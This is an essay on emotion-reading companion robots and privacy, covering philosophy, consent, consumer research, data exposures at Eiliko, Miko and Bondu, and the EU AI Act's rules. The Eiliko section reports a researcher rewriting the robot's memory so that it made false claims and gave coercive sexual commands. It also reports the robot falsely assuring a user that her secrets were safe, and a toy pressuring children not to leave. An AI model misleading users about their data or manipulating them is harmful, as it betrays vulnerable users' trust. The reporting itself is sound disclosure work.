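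The idea that privacy keeps roles apart goes back at least to 1975, when the philosopher James Rachels argued that people maintain different relationships partly by letting different people know different things. Prégent gives the example of Marie, a surgeon in a custody dispute, whose hospital monitors its staff's emotions. A screen announces in front of her colleagues that she is "Not emotionally ready to proceed", and the system suspends her authority to sign orders, despite her record and her composure.

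In Prégent's argument, Marie loses her standing because her colleagues believe the screen over her. Prégent's machine is perfect and real robots are not, but a fallible system would have the same effect if people trusted it enough. The argument therefore already applies wherever carers act on a robot's readings without asking the person.

A little evidence suggests that ordinary people regard emotion sensing as a privacy matter. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, Reynolds and Picard (2004) asked 64 people to imagine a music or news website that detected joy, anger, sadness or excitement through a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse. On a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), people who read only the scenario gave an average rating of 2.6. Those who also read a contract stating who would see the data, and for what purpose, gave an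 average of 3.4, still below the midpoint of 4.

The scenarios were mild, which makes the low scores more striking. But the study was not about robots, no one used a real sensor, and most participants had postgraduate education. The contract text also told people that they had used the system for a month and found that it kept to its terms, so that reassurance may explain some of the improvement.

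### Recording, inference and use

A person can object to someone having a recording of her, to what they infer from it, or to how they use the inference. Mrs Keller might accept a camera that detects falls but not want software to score her mood from the same images.

Inference can produce information that nobody in the room has. A robot can estimate a person's pulse from the colour of her forehead and check her face every ten minutes for a year, which no visitor does. The visible-cue design that Bryant and Howard describe drops the inference about feelings, but the robot still makes a recording and somebody still uses the result.

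The same emotion reading can have very different consequences depending on how it is used. A nurse can respond to "Distressed, 2.10 a.m." by checking on the person, or an insurer can use it to help set a premium.

Philosophers disagree about when a person loses privacy. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin defines privacy as control over what others learn about oneself, so Mrs Keller can lose privacy as soon as she is recorded without her agreement. Kevin Macnish holds that people lose privacy only when someone else obtains the information and understands it. On his view, Mrs Keller loses no privacy if nobody watches the footage.

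Accounts of privacy based only on who may see the information also have trouble explaining what is wrong with reusing it, as Prégent points out. If the same authorised staff move a resident's mood scores from her care plan to a marketing list, no unauthorised person has seen them.

### Contextual integrity and a child's tears

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity handles reuse better because it is based on how information moves. Every social setting, such as a hospital, a school or a friendship, has norms for sharing information. A flow of information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of the setting where people gave the information.

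To describe a flow of information, one specifies whose information it is, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes, for example in confidence. A change in any of these can break a norm, even if the information was in plain view. In Nissenbaum's example, one party that records and stores the contents of someone's shopping cart each time she shops affects her privacy in a way that ten people who each glance into it once do not.

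Suppose that Mrs Keller's nine-year-old granddaughter, Lena, comes to visit and cries because her grandmother does not recognise her.

| Who receives the information | What they receive | On what terms | Fit with the norms of a family visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A visitor passing the door | The sight of a crying child | Tact: comfort her, look away or tell her mother | Good |
| The robot in the room | Video, sound and the reading "sad", which it saves to Mrs Keller's profile | None that Lena knows about | Doubtful |
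| The robot's maker | A clip or a reading, detached from the visit | An agreement with the care home, in which Lena had no part | Poor |

In Nissenbaum's theory, a broken norm signals a possible problem, and the next step is to ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one. The robot's reading could pass this test if it brings a nurse to a child who is alone with a confused grandmother, since a kind visitor would also fetch a nurse. Saving the reading to a profile adds nothing to that help.

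The maker also has a serious argument for collecting recordings from care homes. Emotion software has been trained on too few older and disabled people, so the recordings would make the robots better at caring. But Lena is not a resident, and the maker could get recordings from people who agree to supply them. The robot should therefore not send the maker recordings of her crying for this purpose.

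The theory has weaknesses that show when it is applied to new kinds of machines. Prégent's *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025) objects to how Nissenbaum judged search engines' logs of people's queries by comparing them with library records, which librarians keep confidential. On her own theory, norms get their authority from the setting in which they developed, and the Web is a different setting from a library.

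A companion robot raises the same difficulty, since people could compare it to a pet, a visitor, a nurse or a call button. A dog that sees Lena crying tells nobody, while a nurse might write a note. Whether the robot may save its reading of her emotions therefore depends largely on which comparison we choose.

Prégent concludes that the theory can assess deeply disruptive technologies only in retrospect. That seems too strong for the clip sent to the robot's manufacturer. No pet, visitor, nurse or call button sends a manufacturer a recording of a crying child, so the theory's verdict is the same whichever of them the robot is compared with.

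Custom can also change. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, calls contextual integrity inherently conservative and warns that it may fail when new kinds of moral problem appear. If every care home stored its residents' moods for ten years, storing them would become the norm, and the theory would give less reason to object. Prégent would also ask whether people can still conceal enough for their expressions to serve their purpose, a question that does not depend on custom.

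In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) argues that others may pass on information about someone only if doing so expresses her "deep self", roughly her stable and basic desires, and does not conflict with it. Prégent objects that this could permit the monitoring of Marie, who cares deeply about her patients' safety. The account may suit Mrs Keller better, because her daughter probably knows whether her mother has always hated people fussing over her, even if Mrs Keller can no longer say so.

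### Faces are public and people read them

Anyone nearby can see a face or hear a voice, so it can seem odd to call what faces and voices express private. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made the general form of this argument about street cameras. If a woman does no wrong by watching the street from her window, he asked, what does the camera do differently? Annabelle Lever pointed to the coercive power of the state that runs the cameras, and Benjamin Goold to institutions' ability to monitor people and keep the data. Ryberg replied that neither had shown that the cameras violate privacy in particular.

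Prégent answers that perfect emotion recognition by machines differs in kind from human perception. People interpret each other within a shared situation and revise their views, while a machine issues a diagnosis. She compares this to the shift from mobile phones to smartphones, in which small improvements added up to a different device. But she assumes that a perfect system is different in kind by definition, which is close to assuming what Ryberg denies.

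The fact that anyone can see a person's tears does not settle who may use a robot to score them, combine the scores with last month's or send the results to a company. Robots can also measure things that people nearby cannot see, such as a pulse read from the skin.

People read each other all the time, and much of social life depends on it. Prégent allows for this by distinguishing between losing control of information on one occasion and losing the ability to control it. In her example, Daniel whispers a secret to a friend in a café, and a stranger overhears when the friend repeats it too loudly. Daniel has lost control of that secret, but he can still lower his voice or change tables. If someone drugs his drink and he starts babbling, he has lost the ability to control what he reveals.

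A blush is like an overheard whisper in that the person can explain it, joke about it or change the subject, and a tactful friend can pretend not to have noticed. These responses all work less well if a trusted machine displays an emotion label that contradicts the person.

Dementia complicates the argument because it weakens the ability that Prégent wants to protect. She accepts that monitoring may be justified in residential dementia care, where residents can no longer reliably put pain or fear into words and an alert could bring comfort sooner. When Mrs Keller cried aloud on Monday, the alert brought the help she was probably asking for. Tuesday's case is harder because turning her face into a pillow may be one of the few ways she can still keep something to herself. The exception covers only distress, not her preference for one nurse over another or the feelings of staff and visitors.

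### A robot that forgets

Suppose the robot reads Mrs Keller's face, chooses a song, and deletes both the image and the reading within a second. On Macnish's view, she has lost no privacy because no person has learned anything. Prégent replies that the harm comes earlier, from surroundings where feelings can always be read, whether or not anyone looks.

Her reply applies better to a hospital full of monitors than to a single robot in a bedroom. If that robot passes nothing on, Mrs Keller can still keep her feelings from every person she knows, and the objection largely succeeds.

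It fails when someone else is in the room, because the robot's response reveals what it detected. If the robot suddenly starts to speak soothingly during a visit, the daughter learns that it has classed her mother as distressed. Prégent's character Alfred has the same problem with a smartwatch. At dinner it detects his desire for a friend's spouse and sends "arousal spike (87%)" to his phone, where two guests see it, so deleting the data afterwards would not help him.

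In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Shore Ingber and Andalibi (2025) reviewed the research on technical remedies and concluded that they address some privacy concerns, but key ones persist.

### What a robot adds to a phone or a camera

Someone can hide her face from a fixed camera by turning away, but a robot on wheels can come round the bed. That would correct Tuesday's error, but Mrs Keller could no longer hide her face, so in this case a lower error rate means less privacy. Prégent notes that from the early days of emotion recognition, engineers worried that people could conceal their true feelings, and preferred theories that promised a way round this.

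A robot can also cause the emotion that it records. A camera on the wall would only have filmed Klaus doing his jigsaw, but Navel asked him questions about it, and any irritation they caused could have gone into his profile as stress. A robot could likewise ask Mrs Keller about her husband and score her face while she answers. A friend might ask the same question but would not measure her reaction. Mrs Keller would be confiding in the robot as she would in a companion, while a business might hold the record. According to the University of Oslo's *Is it acceptable for AI to read your emotions?*, apps and robots use the data they read, and so do the companies behind them.

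A robot that people treat as company reduces their privacy, even if it collects no information. In *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Coggins (2024) argues that robot ethicists have mostly reduced privacy to the proper handling of information. A guest who will not leave also takes away the host's privacy, without learning anything new about them.

Coggins retells a story about Kismet, a robot at MIT that imitated human facial expressions. Students who worked late near it put up a curtain because its gaze distracted them and eye contact prompted it to start an interaction. Unlike people who tape over webcams to avoid being recorded, the students wanted to avoid the robot's company. This is one anecdote in a philosophical argument, but it fits research Coggins cites on how readily people respond socially to machines that seem to understand them.

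Phones are worse for privacy than robots in some respects. A phone goes almost everywhere with its owner and can provoke strong feelings, while ElliQ sits on a table. But ElliQ often starts the conversation itself, and a visitor like Lena is far more likely to talk to a robot than to her grandmother's phone. A lonely person may want a robot that speaks first, but it intrudes when it fails to detect that she wants to be alone, or when she feels rude ignoring it.

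### When the reading is false

Suppose the robot tells Mrs Keller's daughter that her mother was angry during the visit, when in fact she was in pain. On a view like Macnish's, it is hard to see any loss of privacy, because there was no anger for the daughter to learn about. By contrast, the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) treats misreading as a threat to emotional privacy, and each view is right about part of the case.

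The robot recorded and analysed Mrs Keller even if it labelled her emotion incorrectly, just as someone who opens another person's letter and misunderstands it has still opened the letter. If it was wrong to record or analyse her, a mistaken label does not excuse it.

The false label can also take away her say in how others see her. In Prégent's story, Marie's colleagues saw only the machine's reading on a screen, not what she felt, and that was enough to undo her composure. The reading was accurate, but they could not have told if it were false. Similarly, in many American states a person can sue over publicity that puts her in a "false light", and lawyers class this as a privacy claim.

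Other false readings are mistakes that barely affect anyone's privacy. When the robot classed Wednesday's laughter as distress, it alerted the nurse, who would need to know if Mrs Keller was distressed. The nurse could see at once that nothing was wrong, though the error wasted some of her time.

The difference matters because the remedies can conflict. A wrong description calls for a correction, while an invasion of privacy calls for less information to reach other people. To show that she wasn't angry, Mrs Keller has to explain that she was in pain, and perhaps where. If she had been hiding the pain so as not to worry her daughter, the correction would reveal a secret that the false reading had not exposed.

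## Consent and the handling of emotional records

Makers of companion robots usually justify recording people's feelings by saying that the users agreed to it. Agreement matters because someone who chooses to tell a robot that she misses her husband, and knows who else will hear it, gives up no secret she wanted to keep. But the person who sets up the robot and taps "accept" often knows little about what will happen to the data, and may not be the person the robot records.

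Medicine has long judged whether an agreement is valid by the standard of informed consent, whose four conditions also apply to robots that read emotions. The person must have the relevant information, understand it, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw later.

Two of these are harder to meet for emotional readings than for an ordinary gadget. The information has to cover what the robot infers and who uses the result, because someone who lets a robot listen so that it can answer her has not agreed to a mood score. Withdrawal is also incomplete, since a nurse cannot unread an alert. If a company trains a language model on people's conversations, the model can memorise personal details and leak them, as Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is it always watching?*

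### Four people and the same robot

Lena, the nine-year-old granddaughter, is unlikely to understand what the robot does. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), by the American campaign group Fairplay, cites studies in which children did not fully grasp that AI toys record or analyse them, and adds that children often confide in a favourite toy anyway. Some toys also make it harder for a child to stop playing. In a letter to Miko, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn, two senators cited testers who found that the company's robot sometimes expressed disappointment, even shaking, when a user said they had to leave.

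American law requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13 (Brookings, 2026). A parent can understand more than Lena can, but may also be the person from whom a child is keeping a secret. Bondu, a conversational toy that is not known to read emotions, lets parents check their children's conversations, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026). If a child tells such a toy that she is afraid of her father, he may find out.

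Mrs Keller's dementia does not automatically rule out her consent, because doctors assess capacity separately for each decision. On a good morning she may well understand that the robot listens and calls the nurse if she cries, but she probably can't weigh up letting a company store her data on its servers for several years. By evening she may have forgotten the whole explanation, and she will then confide in the robot without the knowledge that made her agreement meaningful.

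Mrs Keller's daughter can decide for her, guided by what her mother would have wanted and ideally by wishes Mrs Keller wrote down soon after her diagnosis. But the daughter's consent should not override how Mrs Keller behaves now. Researchers who work with people with dementia often treat consent as a continuing process, looking for signs of willingness at every session and stopping when the person becomes uneasy. If Mrs Keller hangs a towel over the robot's face, she has withdrawn consent. The robot could also back off whenever its readings suggest that its approach agitates her, though it would have to read her emotions to do this.

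To consent freely, a care home resident needs a real alternative to the robot. If the night nurse relies on the robot's alerts, refusing it could mean that nobody checks on the resident unless the home offers ordinary rounds.

Nobody has told a neighbour who visits Mrs Keller that the robot records visitors or estimates their moods. If he found out, he could refuse only by giving up the visit. He has no account with the maker and no reason to suspect that there is anything to delete. Mrs Keller cannot consent for him, because the feelings are his. Fairplay raises the same problem with toys, which may record a child's friends without their parents' consent.

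The fourth person, Mr Brandt, is a hypothetical widower of 78 with a clear mind who lives alone. He buys a companion robot, reads the privacy policy and understands it. Formally, his consent is as good as anyone's could be.

A lonely man can freely accept a robot's company, just as a patient in severe pain can validly agree to surgery. Needing something badly is different from being forced to take it. But if the robot can hold a conversation without keeping a profile of his moods, the maker should offer conversation without the profile. Requiring the profile would wrong him, because the maker would be using his loneliness to obtain a record he might otherwise refuse.

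Withdrawing consent gets harder for Mr Brandt every month. After a year, the robot can ask about his sister's operation and avoid mentioning the boat he sold. Deleting the record would erase that familiarity. Refusing would have been easier on the first day, but he did not yet know what he would be refusing.

### Why information may not be enough

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Manitoba, doubt that more information would fix consent like Mr Brandt's. They argue that a social robot displays the outward signs of states it does not have. For example, it keeps eye contact so that the user feels it is paying attention, when it is only tracking a face. People respond with social instincts already present in infancy, and may keep doing so even when they know that the robot is a machine. If so, a user may be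 unable to make a meaningful decision however much the maker tells him.

In experiments the paper cites, one robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background, and another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. Boxie, a small robot from MIT, obtained a great deal of personal information because people found it "adorable and unthreatening". Children have told robots secrets that they would not tell an adult. People also comply more with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen, and feel more sympathy for it, so experience with phones and websites may not prepare them for a robot's influence.

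A robot's body can also mislead people. Someone who sees it close its eyes will assume it can't see, but it may have a camera elsewhere. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that tracks the customer's face and body to infer his state while searching his public social media posts. A human salesperson also reads customers, but more slowly, and the customer knows roughly what to expect.

These experiments show that robots influence people. The argument also requires that people can't resist the influence even when they know about it, but the experiments, as the paper describes them, do not compare people who were warned with people who were not. Berzuk and colleagues support this claim mainly by analogy with film viewers, who become attached to characters they know are fictional. Research on chatbots provides some support, since Bell and colleagues cite studies in which people disclosed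 sensitive information to language models even after being warned against it.

People who cry at a film they know is fiction can still decide to leave the cinema. In the same way, Mr Brandt can feel that the robot cares about him and still switch off its memory. This argument works for decisions he makes in advance and away from the robot. It works much less well for what he says to it at eleven at night, because nobody makes a separate decision about each sentence of a conversation. A maker could let him decide afterwards by showing him every morning what the robot saved, with the option to delete it.

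The argument may also rule out consent in too many cases. Dogs, warm-hearted doctors and good salespeople all trigger feelings that we cannot switch off, yet nobody concludes that their owners, patients and customers cannot consent. Berzuk and colleagues answer that a person is vulnerable in return, whereas a robot influences people without being open to influence in the same way. That is a real difference, but advertising is just as one-sided, and most adults learn to discount it. People might learn to discount robots' influence too, though few have had the chance so far.

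If Mr Brandt cannot consent, somebody else must decide whether he may have a companion, and he could reasonably resent that. Berzuk and colleagues do not go that far. They say the risks depend on a robot's design and the context of its use, and they propose goals for designers. Their case study is an earlier experiment in which a child with autism spent about 15 minutes with a small humanoid robot called NAO. He made more eye contact with it than with his teacher, and the experimenters warned of "permanent attachment". The benefit and the risk probably had the same cause, so a warning label could not remove one and keep the other.

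The argument shows that consent is weak protection for what people reveal once they are talking to a social robot, which is a good reason for makers to store less of this information than users would allow. It does not show that nobody can validly consent to using one.

### What American consumers fear and want

Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in March and April 2024. They recruited the interviewees through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, with an advertisement that did not mention privacy. All of the interviewees had owned a smart home device and used an AI chatbot. The 12 women and 7 men had an average age of 46.

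The researchers reviewed five home robots sold on Amazon, including Eilik, and combined their features into a specification for one robot. It could recognise faces and voices, express itself, adapt to its user, map the home and connect to the internet. The interviewers then described seven situations, four defined by the robot's user (the participant, a child, an older adult or the whole household) and three by its purpose (education, medical care or psychological therapy). They brought up privacy and security only in the final part of the interview, so any earlier worries came from the participants.

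The researchers told participants they were collecting feedback for a company, to make the robot seem real. Their university's ethics board approved this deception. Afterwards the researchers told the participants the truth and offered to remove their data, and nobody accepted. An offer to withdraw is most useful when people have the full facts, as these participants did. A robot's user, however, typically gets a right to withdraw on the first day, before seeing what the robot infers.

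About half of the participants did not know the term "social robot". Most explained it by comparing it to something familiar, such as Alexa or ChatGPT, and they found it hard to identify risks in a product so new to them. ("Most" in this study means 55% to 75%, or 11 to 14 people.) Many were still interested in having a social robot.

Their worries depended heavily on the situation. In education they worried most about misinformation, and in medical use about whether the robot was reliable. They also worried about what a robot could infer from their data, and about threats to their physical, mental and social privacy that a smart speaker does not pose. They wanted tangible controls and a clear sign when the robot was collecting data.

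Participants expected HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to cover the robot in medical uses, but it currently doesn't. A person who relies on a protection that doesn't exist has misunderstood the agreement, even if the maker never said anything false.

When the robot was for a child, participants wanted complete control of the data and preferred the robot to ask permission each time it used any. This is close to ideal consent, but people would soon tire of it. A robot that checked a child's mood every ten minutes would ask 24 times in a four-hour afternoon, and the answers would mean very little long before the last request. Asking once for each new kind of use would be more practical. Children can take part in that choice. Bell and colleagues describe a workshop where parents and children from six families negotiated which privacy-sensitive tasks a robot could do.

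Nineteen interviews can show what kinds of worry exist, but not how common they are. The participants were mostly highly educated and aged 35 to 54, they were imagining the robot, and no child or older person was interviewed directly. Bell and colleagues also cite an analysis of YouTube and Bilibili reviews of home robots in which privacy accounted for 7% of the comments, so people may think about privacy much less when they are not being interviewed.

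### Eiliko

In October 2026, The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko, a small bag charm that supposedly reacts to its owner's mood. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. That is about 190 conversations per robot. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles, and the largest share came from the United States.

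The company's service had also analysed the conversations and built profiles listing names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. It stored these with email and internet addresses. The profile of a 52-year-old customer service worker called Lucy recorded that she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated".

Such a sentence is an emotional reading that the service produced from conversation alone. It may be wrong, since Lucy might just have had one bad evening. It would hurt her either way, because a fraudster could use a true reading to decide whom to approach and how, and a false one would still describe her to strangers as lonely. It also describes her relatives, who may never have spoken to the robot, as people she finds hard to trust.

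Azdoufal could search all the conversations by keyword, and a search for "suicide" returned passages in which users had asked about death. The service also kept photographs of children and short sound recordings at publicly accessible web addresses. One recording had a baby crying in the background. Eiliko has no camera, so the photographs cannot have come from it, but a larger robot from the same company does have one.

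The Verge then tested whether a new owner would also be exposed. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day, and within minutes Azdoufal had the full transcript. When the reporter asked whether Eiliko ever passed on what people told it, the robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." A language model generated that reassurance, which had no connection to how the company stored its data. Whether or not this counts as deception, it shows that users can be misinformed when they do the natural thing and ask the robot.

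Azdoufal could also change what the robot said. With the reporter's knowledge, he altered its memory, after which it called her or him Martha, claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat. Some safeguards still worked, such as a warning against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test the robot gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make such changes on every Eiliko at once.

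The two weaknesses are worse together, because someone who could read that Lucy felt isolated could also have chosen what her companion said to her next. An owner's consent to talk to Eiliko did not cover talking to someone who had taken control of it.

TechSpot reported that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure. Under the privacy policy for its products and services, the company "typically" keeps voice data only temporarily during processing, keeps encrypted face templates for as long as the account exists, and requires a guardian's consent for users under 18. A parent who read the sentence on voice data would have had little reason to expect recordings of children's homes to be stored on a server, though the word "typically" allows for exceptions. Deleting a recording also does not delete the transcript or profile that the service has already made from it.

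### Miko and Bondu

Two other companies had exposed children's conversations earlier in the year. In February, the staff of Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal tested a Miko 3 and reported that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses. These covered thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations with children going back to December 2025. Senator Blumenthal's office wrote in *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* that Miko removed the files from public view after receiving the senators' letter.

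The Miko exposure was much narrower than Eiliko's, because it contained only the robot's half of each conversation and the senators mentioned no inferred profiles. But the robot's replies can reveal what the child said, and the files often included children's names and details of what they had discussed. A reply such as "I'm sorry that you miss your dad, Leo" discloses the child's name and feelings. The better a robot responds to feelings, the more its replies reveal them, so a company that deletes every recording of a child's voice but saves the replies still has emotional records.

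Miko told reporters that it processes all visual data on the robot and never sends it to the cloud or shares it. It also said that face recognition was optional and that parents could close a shutter over the camera, as OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported. The senators asked why Miko's policy allowed it to store biometric data for up to three years after a customer last used the product. Miko's statements can be consistent with its policy, because a policy may permit more than a company does. But parents can consent only to the policy, and they have no way to check what the company does.

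Researchers reported in January 2026 that Bondu, the toy that lets parents review conversations, had left children's transcripts and personal data open to the public through an online portal. Axios wrote that the company took the portal down and relaunched it the next day with authentication. Bondu and Miko both acted promptly once outsiders had found the problem, but neither could be certain what earlier visitors had copied, and a child's secrets, unlike a password, cannot be changed after they are exposed.

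### Protections and what they cost

All of these products need at least ordinary security, such as access controls and encryption. The measures below either leave less for an intruder to find if that security fails or give some choice to people who never accepted the terms.

A robot can analyse faces and voices on its own chip and send nothing out. An intruder then has to break into robots one at a time instead of reaching 68,000 households through one service. But the robot needs either a more expensive chip and a larger battery or a smaller language model that makes poorer conversation. The data stored on it also makes it worth stealing, and an owner who sells it second-hand may hand over a year of private conversations. Processing images locally achieves little if the robot then uploads the results, as the children's robot Moxie did with its facial expression data.

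A robot can delete its raw video and sound and keep only its emotion readings. This prevents strangers from seeing footage of people in tears, but it leaves most of the emotional information in place. Suppose the robot saves a time and three distress scores every five seconds, at 16 bytes per entry. A year of one person's records would take up about 100 megabytes, as much as a few minutes of good-quality video.

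Deleting a recording also destroys the evidence that could correct a misreading. On Wednesday the robot scored Mrs Keller's laughter as distress. Without the sound, "distressed, 0.62" stays in her record permanently, and the only evidence against it is her daughter's memory. Keeping the recording for a day, so that the nurse can check an alert and correct the score, seems a fair compromise, though an intruder could access it during that time.

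**Keeping no profile** would have protected Lucy better than anything else on the list except sound security, because there would have been no description of her to read. It would also remove most of what Mr Brandt likes about the robot. It could be cruel to Mrs Keller, because a robot without memory might ask her every evening how her husband is. A maker could separate facts from feelings, so that the robot remembers that her husband has died and that she likes the radio, but not how sad she sounded on each of the past 200 nights. The robot would then lose the personal baseline that might reduce its false alarms. Deleting the scores after, say, 30 days keeps a recent baseline and stops the record from growing.

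**Visible indicators.** A light that comes on with the camera or microphone meets one of the wishes of Bell and colleagues' participants. In the safest design, the light is wired into the sensor's power supply, so no software can run the sensor with the light off. But Common Sense Media, which tested three AI toys including Miko 3, found that some toys are always listening. On those toys the light would always be on, and people stop noticing a light that never changes. The light also shows only that the robot is recording, not whether it is inferring a person's mood.

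A shutter is easier to understand, even for a child, because a covered lens cannot capture images. But it also disables every useful function that depends on the camera, such as fall detection, and Mrs Keller may forget to reopen it.

**Spoken notices.** When the neighbour comes in, the robot could announce, "I can hear you, and I estimate people's moods. The nurse can see my notes." This is the only measure here that reliably informs someone who has never heard of the robot. The maker should write the announcement and keep its wording fixed, because Eiliko's reply about secrets shows what can happen when a language model composes it. Hearing it at every arrival would irritate staff who enter twenty times a day, and it might embarrass Mrs Keller in front of her guests. It also comes slightly late, because the robot has to detect visitors before it can warn them. A notice on the door would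 inform visitors before they enter, if they read it.

A guest mode stops the robot from analysing and saving emotions while anyone except its user is present. It would have prevented Wednesday's false alarm, because Mrs Keller's daughter was in the room. Pausing the analysis does little harm in a private room, where a visitor can fetch help. In a shared lounge, somebody else is always present, so the robot would never read anyone's emotions.

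The difficult part is recognising a guest. If the robot identifies its user by her face, it has to scan every visitor's face to rule them out. Counting the people in the room intrudes less, but fails when Lena is alone there while her grandmother is in the bathroom. A button on the robot works only if somebody remembers to press it. Even a perfect guest mode would not prevent every record of a guest's emotions, since Mrs Keller may tell the robot that evening that Lena cried.

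Most of these measures mean a higher price or a less talkative companion for the buyer, while many of the benefits go to visitors, relatives and children who had no part in the purchase. Makers therefore have little commercial reason to offer a good guest mode unless buyers care about their guests or a law requires it.

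## What the law counts as emotion recognition

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required a care home that uses an emotion recognition system to tell everyone exposed to it, including visitors and children. It does not require a guest mode. The Act also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and from December 2027 it will impose strict product rules on the rest. These rules apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition, and some of the robots described so far do not.

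### The definition and its edges

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics. These include face, voice, gait, heartbeat, eye movements and typing rhythm. The data need not reveal who the person is.

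The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. Regulators will work from them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) covers the banned uses. *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted in final form on 20 July, covers what companies must tell people. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers high-risk systems, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that a final version is due by the end of the year.

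Applied to Mrs Keller, the Commission's examples come out like this:

| What the robot does | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes that she is smiling | No | A smile is a readily apparent expression |
| Concludes from the smile that she is happy | Yes | It infers an emotion from her face |
| Concludes from her face that she is tired or in pain | No | Fatigue and pain are physical states |
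| Concludes from her voice that she has an angry attitude | Yes | Calling an emotion an attitude changes nothing |
| Concludes from the words of a letter she typed that she is sad | No | The words are not biometric data |
| Concludes the same from the way she typed it | Yes | Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic |

Bryant and Howard's visible-cue design distinguishes a smile from happiness, as the Act does. A robot that messages the nurse "distressed" meets the Act's definition of emotion recognition, but one that messages "loud voice and crying sounds" does not, so makers have a reason to prefer the more cautious message.

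Robot makers may be tempted to stop labelling emotions but keep inferring them. Suppose a robot never stores the word "sad" but plays soothing music whenever it detects crying. Its maker would have a weak defence in saying that the robot merely responds to a sound. The exclusion for detecting expressions does not cover software that uses them to infer emotions, and soothing music only makes sense as a response to crying if the crying is taken as a sign of distress.

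The exclusion of pain is awkward in a care home. A lowered brow can go with either pain or anger, so two robots could run nearly identical software on the same face, and only the one that reported "angry" would be an emotion recognition system. The maker of a pain monitor would probably have to meet the rules for medical devices instead. "Distress" covers both pain and anger, and the European Commission wants regulators to read "emotion" broadly, so a maker whose robot detects distress should assume that it counts as an emotion recognition system.

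Because the definition includes "intentions", it may cover robots that are not sold as emotion readers. One of the Commission's examples is a police body camera that judges from posture and movement whether someone is likely to start a fight. A companion robot that judges from a person's gaze whether she wants to talk is also inferring an intention, though a much more harmless one.

According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, a system's purpose is what its provider says it is, and sales material counts as evidence. A company that advertises a robot's ability to understand emotions therefore helps to prove that the robot is an emotion recognition system, even if the advertisement exaggerates. Under the draft guidelines, regulators would assess a robot's combined software as one system, even if the maker bought the face software from one supplier and the language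 model from another. Mrs Keller's robot, which adds scores for face, voice and words into a single distress score, would as a whole count as an emotion recognition system.

### Loneliness read from conversation

Eiliko's service inferred from conversation that Lucy "currently feels isolated". A European regulator would probably not class the service as emotion recognition, even though it described her feelings, because the definition excludes analysis of text alone.

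Lucy spoke to the charm instead of typing, which makes it harder to classify. If one program turns her speech into text and another analyses the text, the better view is that the inference still rests on words, because the sound of her voice did not affect it. But some newer models take in sound directly and produce a reply in one step, so nobody can separate what she said from how tired she sounded. A maker using such a model would have to show that tone plays no part in the profile, which would be hard. The European Commission does not generally treat language-based companions as high-risk, but it warns that some may be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

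Two arguments support limiting the legal definition of emotion recognition to systems that use biometric data. People have more control over their words than over their heartbeat or the tremor in their voice, so someone who tells a robot that she is lonely has chosen to share that, which is the discretion Prégent wants to protect. Without the limit, the rules would also cover software that sorts product reviews by whether the customer is pleased or annoyed.

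The definition leaves out emotions inferred from words, which protects privacy poorly. Lucy did not choose the sentence in her profile. The service inferred it, and an intruder who reads it learns the same thing whether it came from her words or her face. The legislators justified their strictness partly by doubting the science of reading emotions from bodies, so the distinction makes sense as a response to inaccuracy. But software matched people's own reports most closely when they were talking about things that mattered to them, which is the kind of talk a companion robot encourages. The robot can therefore learn the most intimate facts about a person from words that the definition does not cover.

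Other rules still cover such a robot. Its provider must make clear that it is an AI system, and data protection law applies to the profile. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also apply to the robot.

### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace and in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The ban exists because the imbalance of power makes it hard for employees and pupils to refuse. Consent is therefore not an exception, even if a worker or a parent signs a form.

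The article does not mention biometric data. The European Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data, for consistency with the definition in Article 3(39). That interpretation is sensible, but a court could take the words literally and extend the ban to software that infers boredom from a pupil's typed answers.

"Workplace" includes shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects volunteers, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. "Education institution" covers public and private bodies, normally officially accredited, for students of any age.

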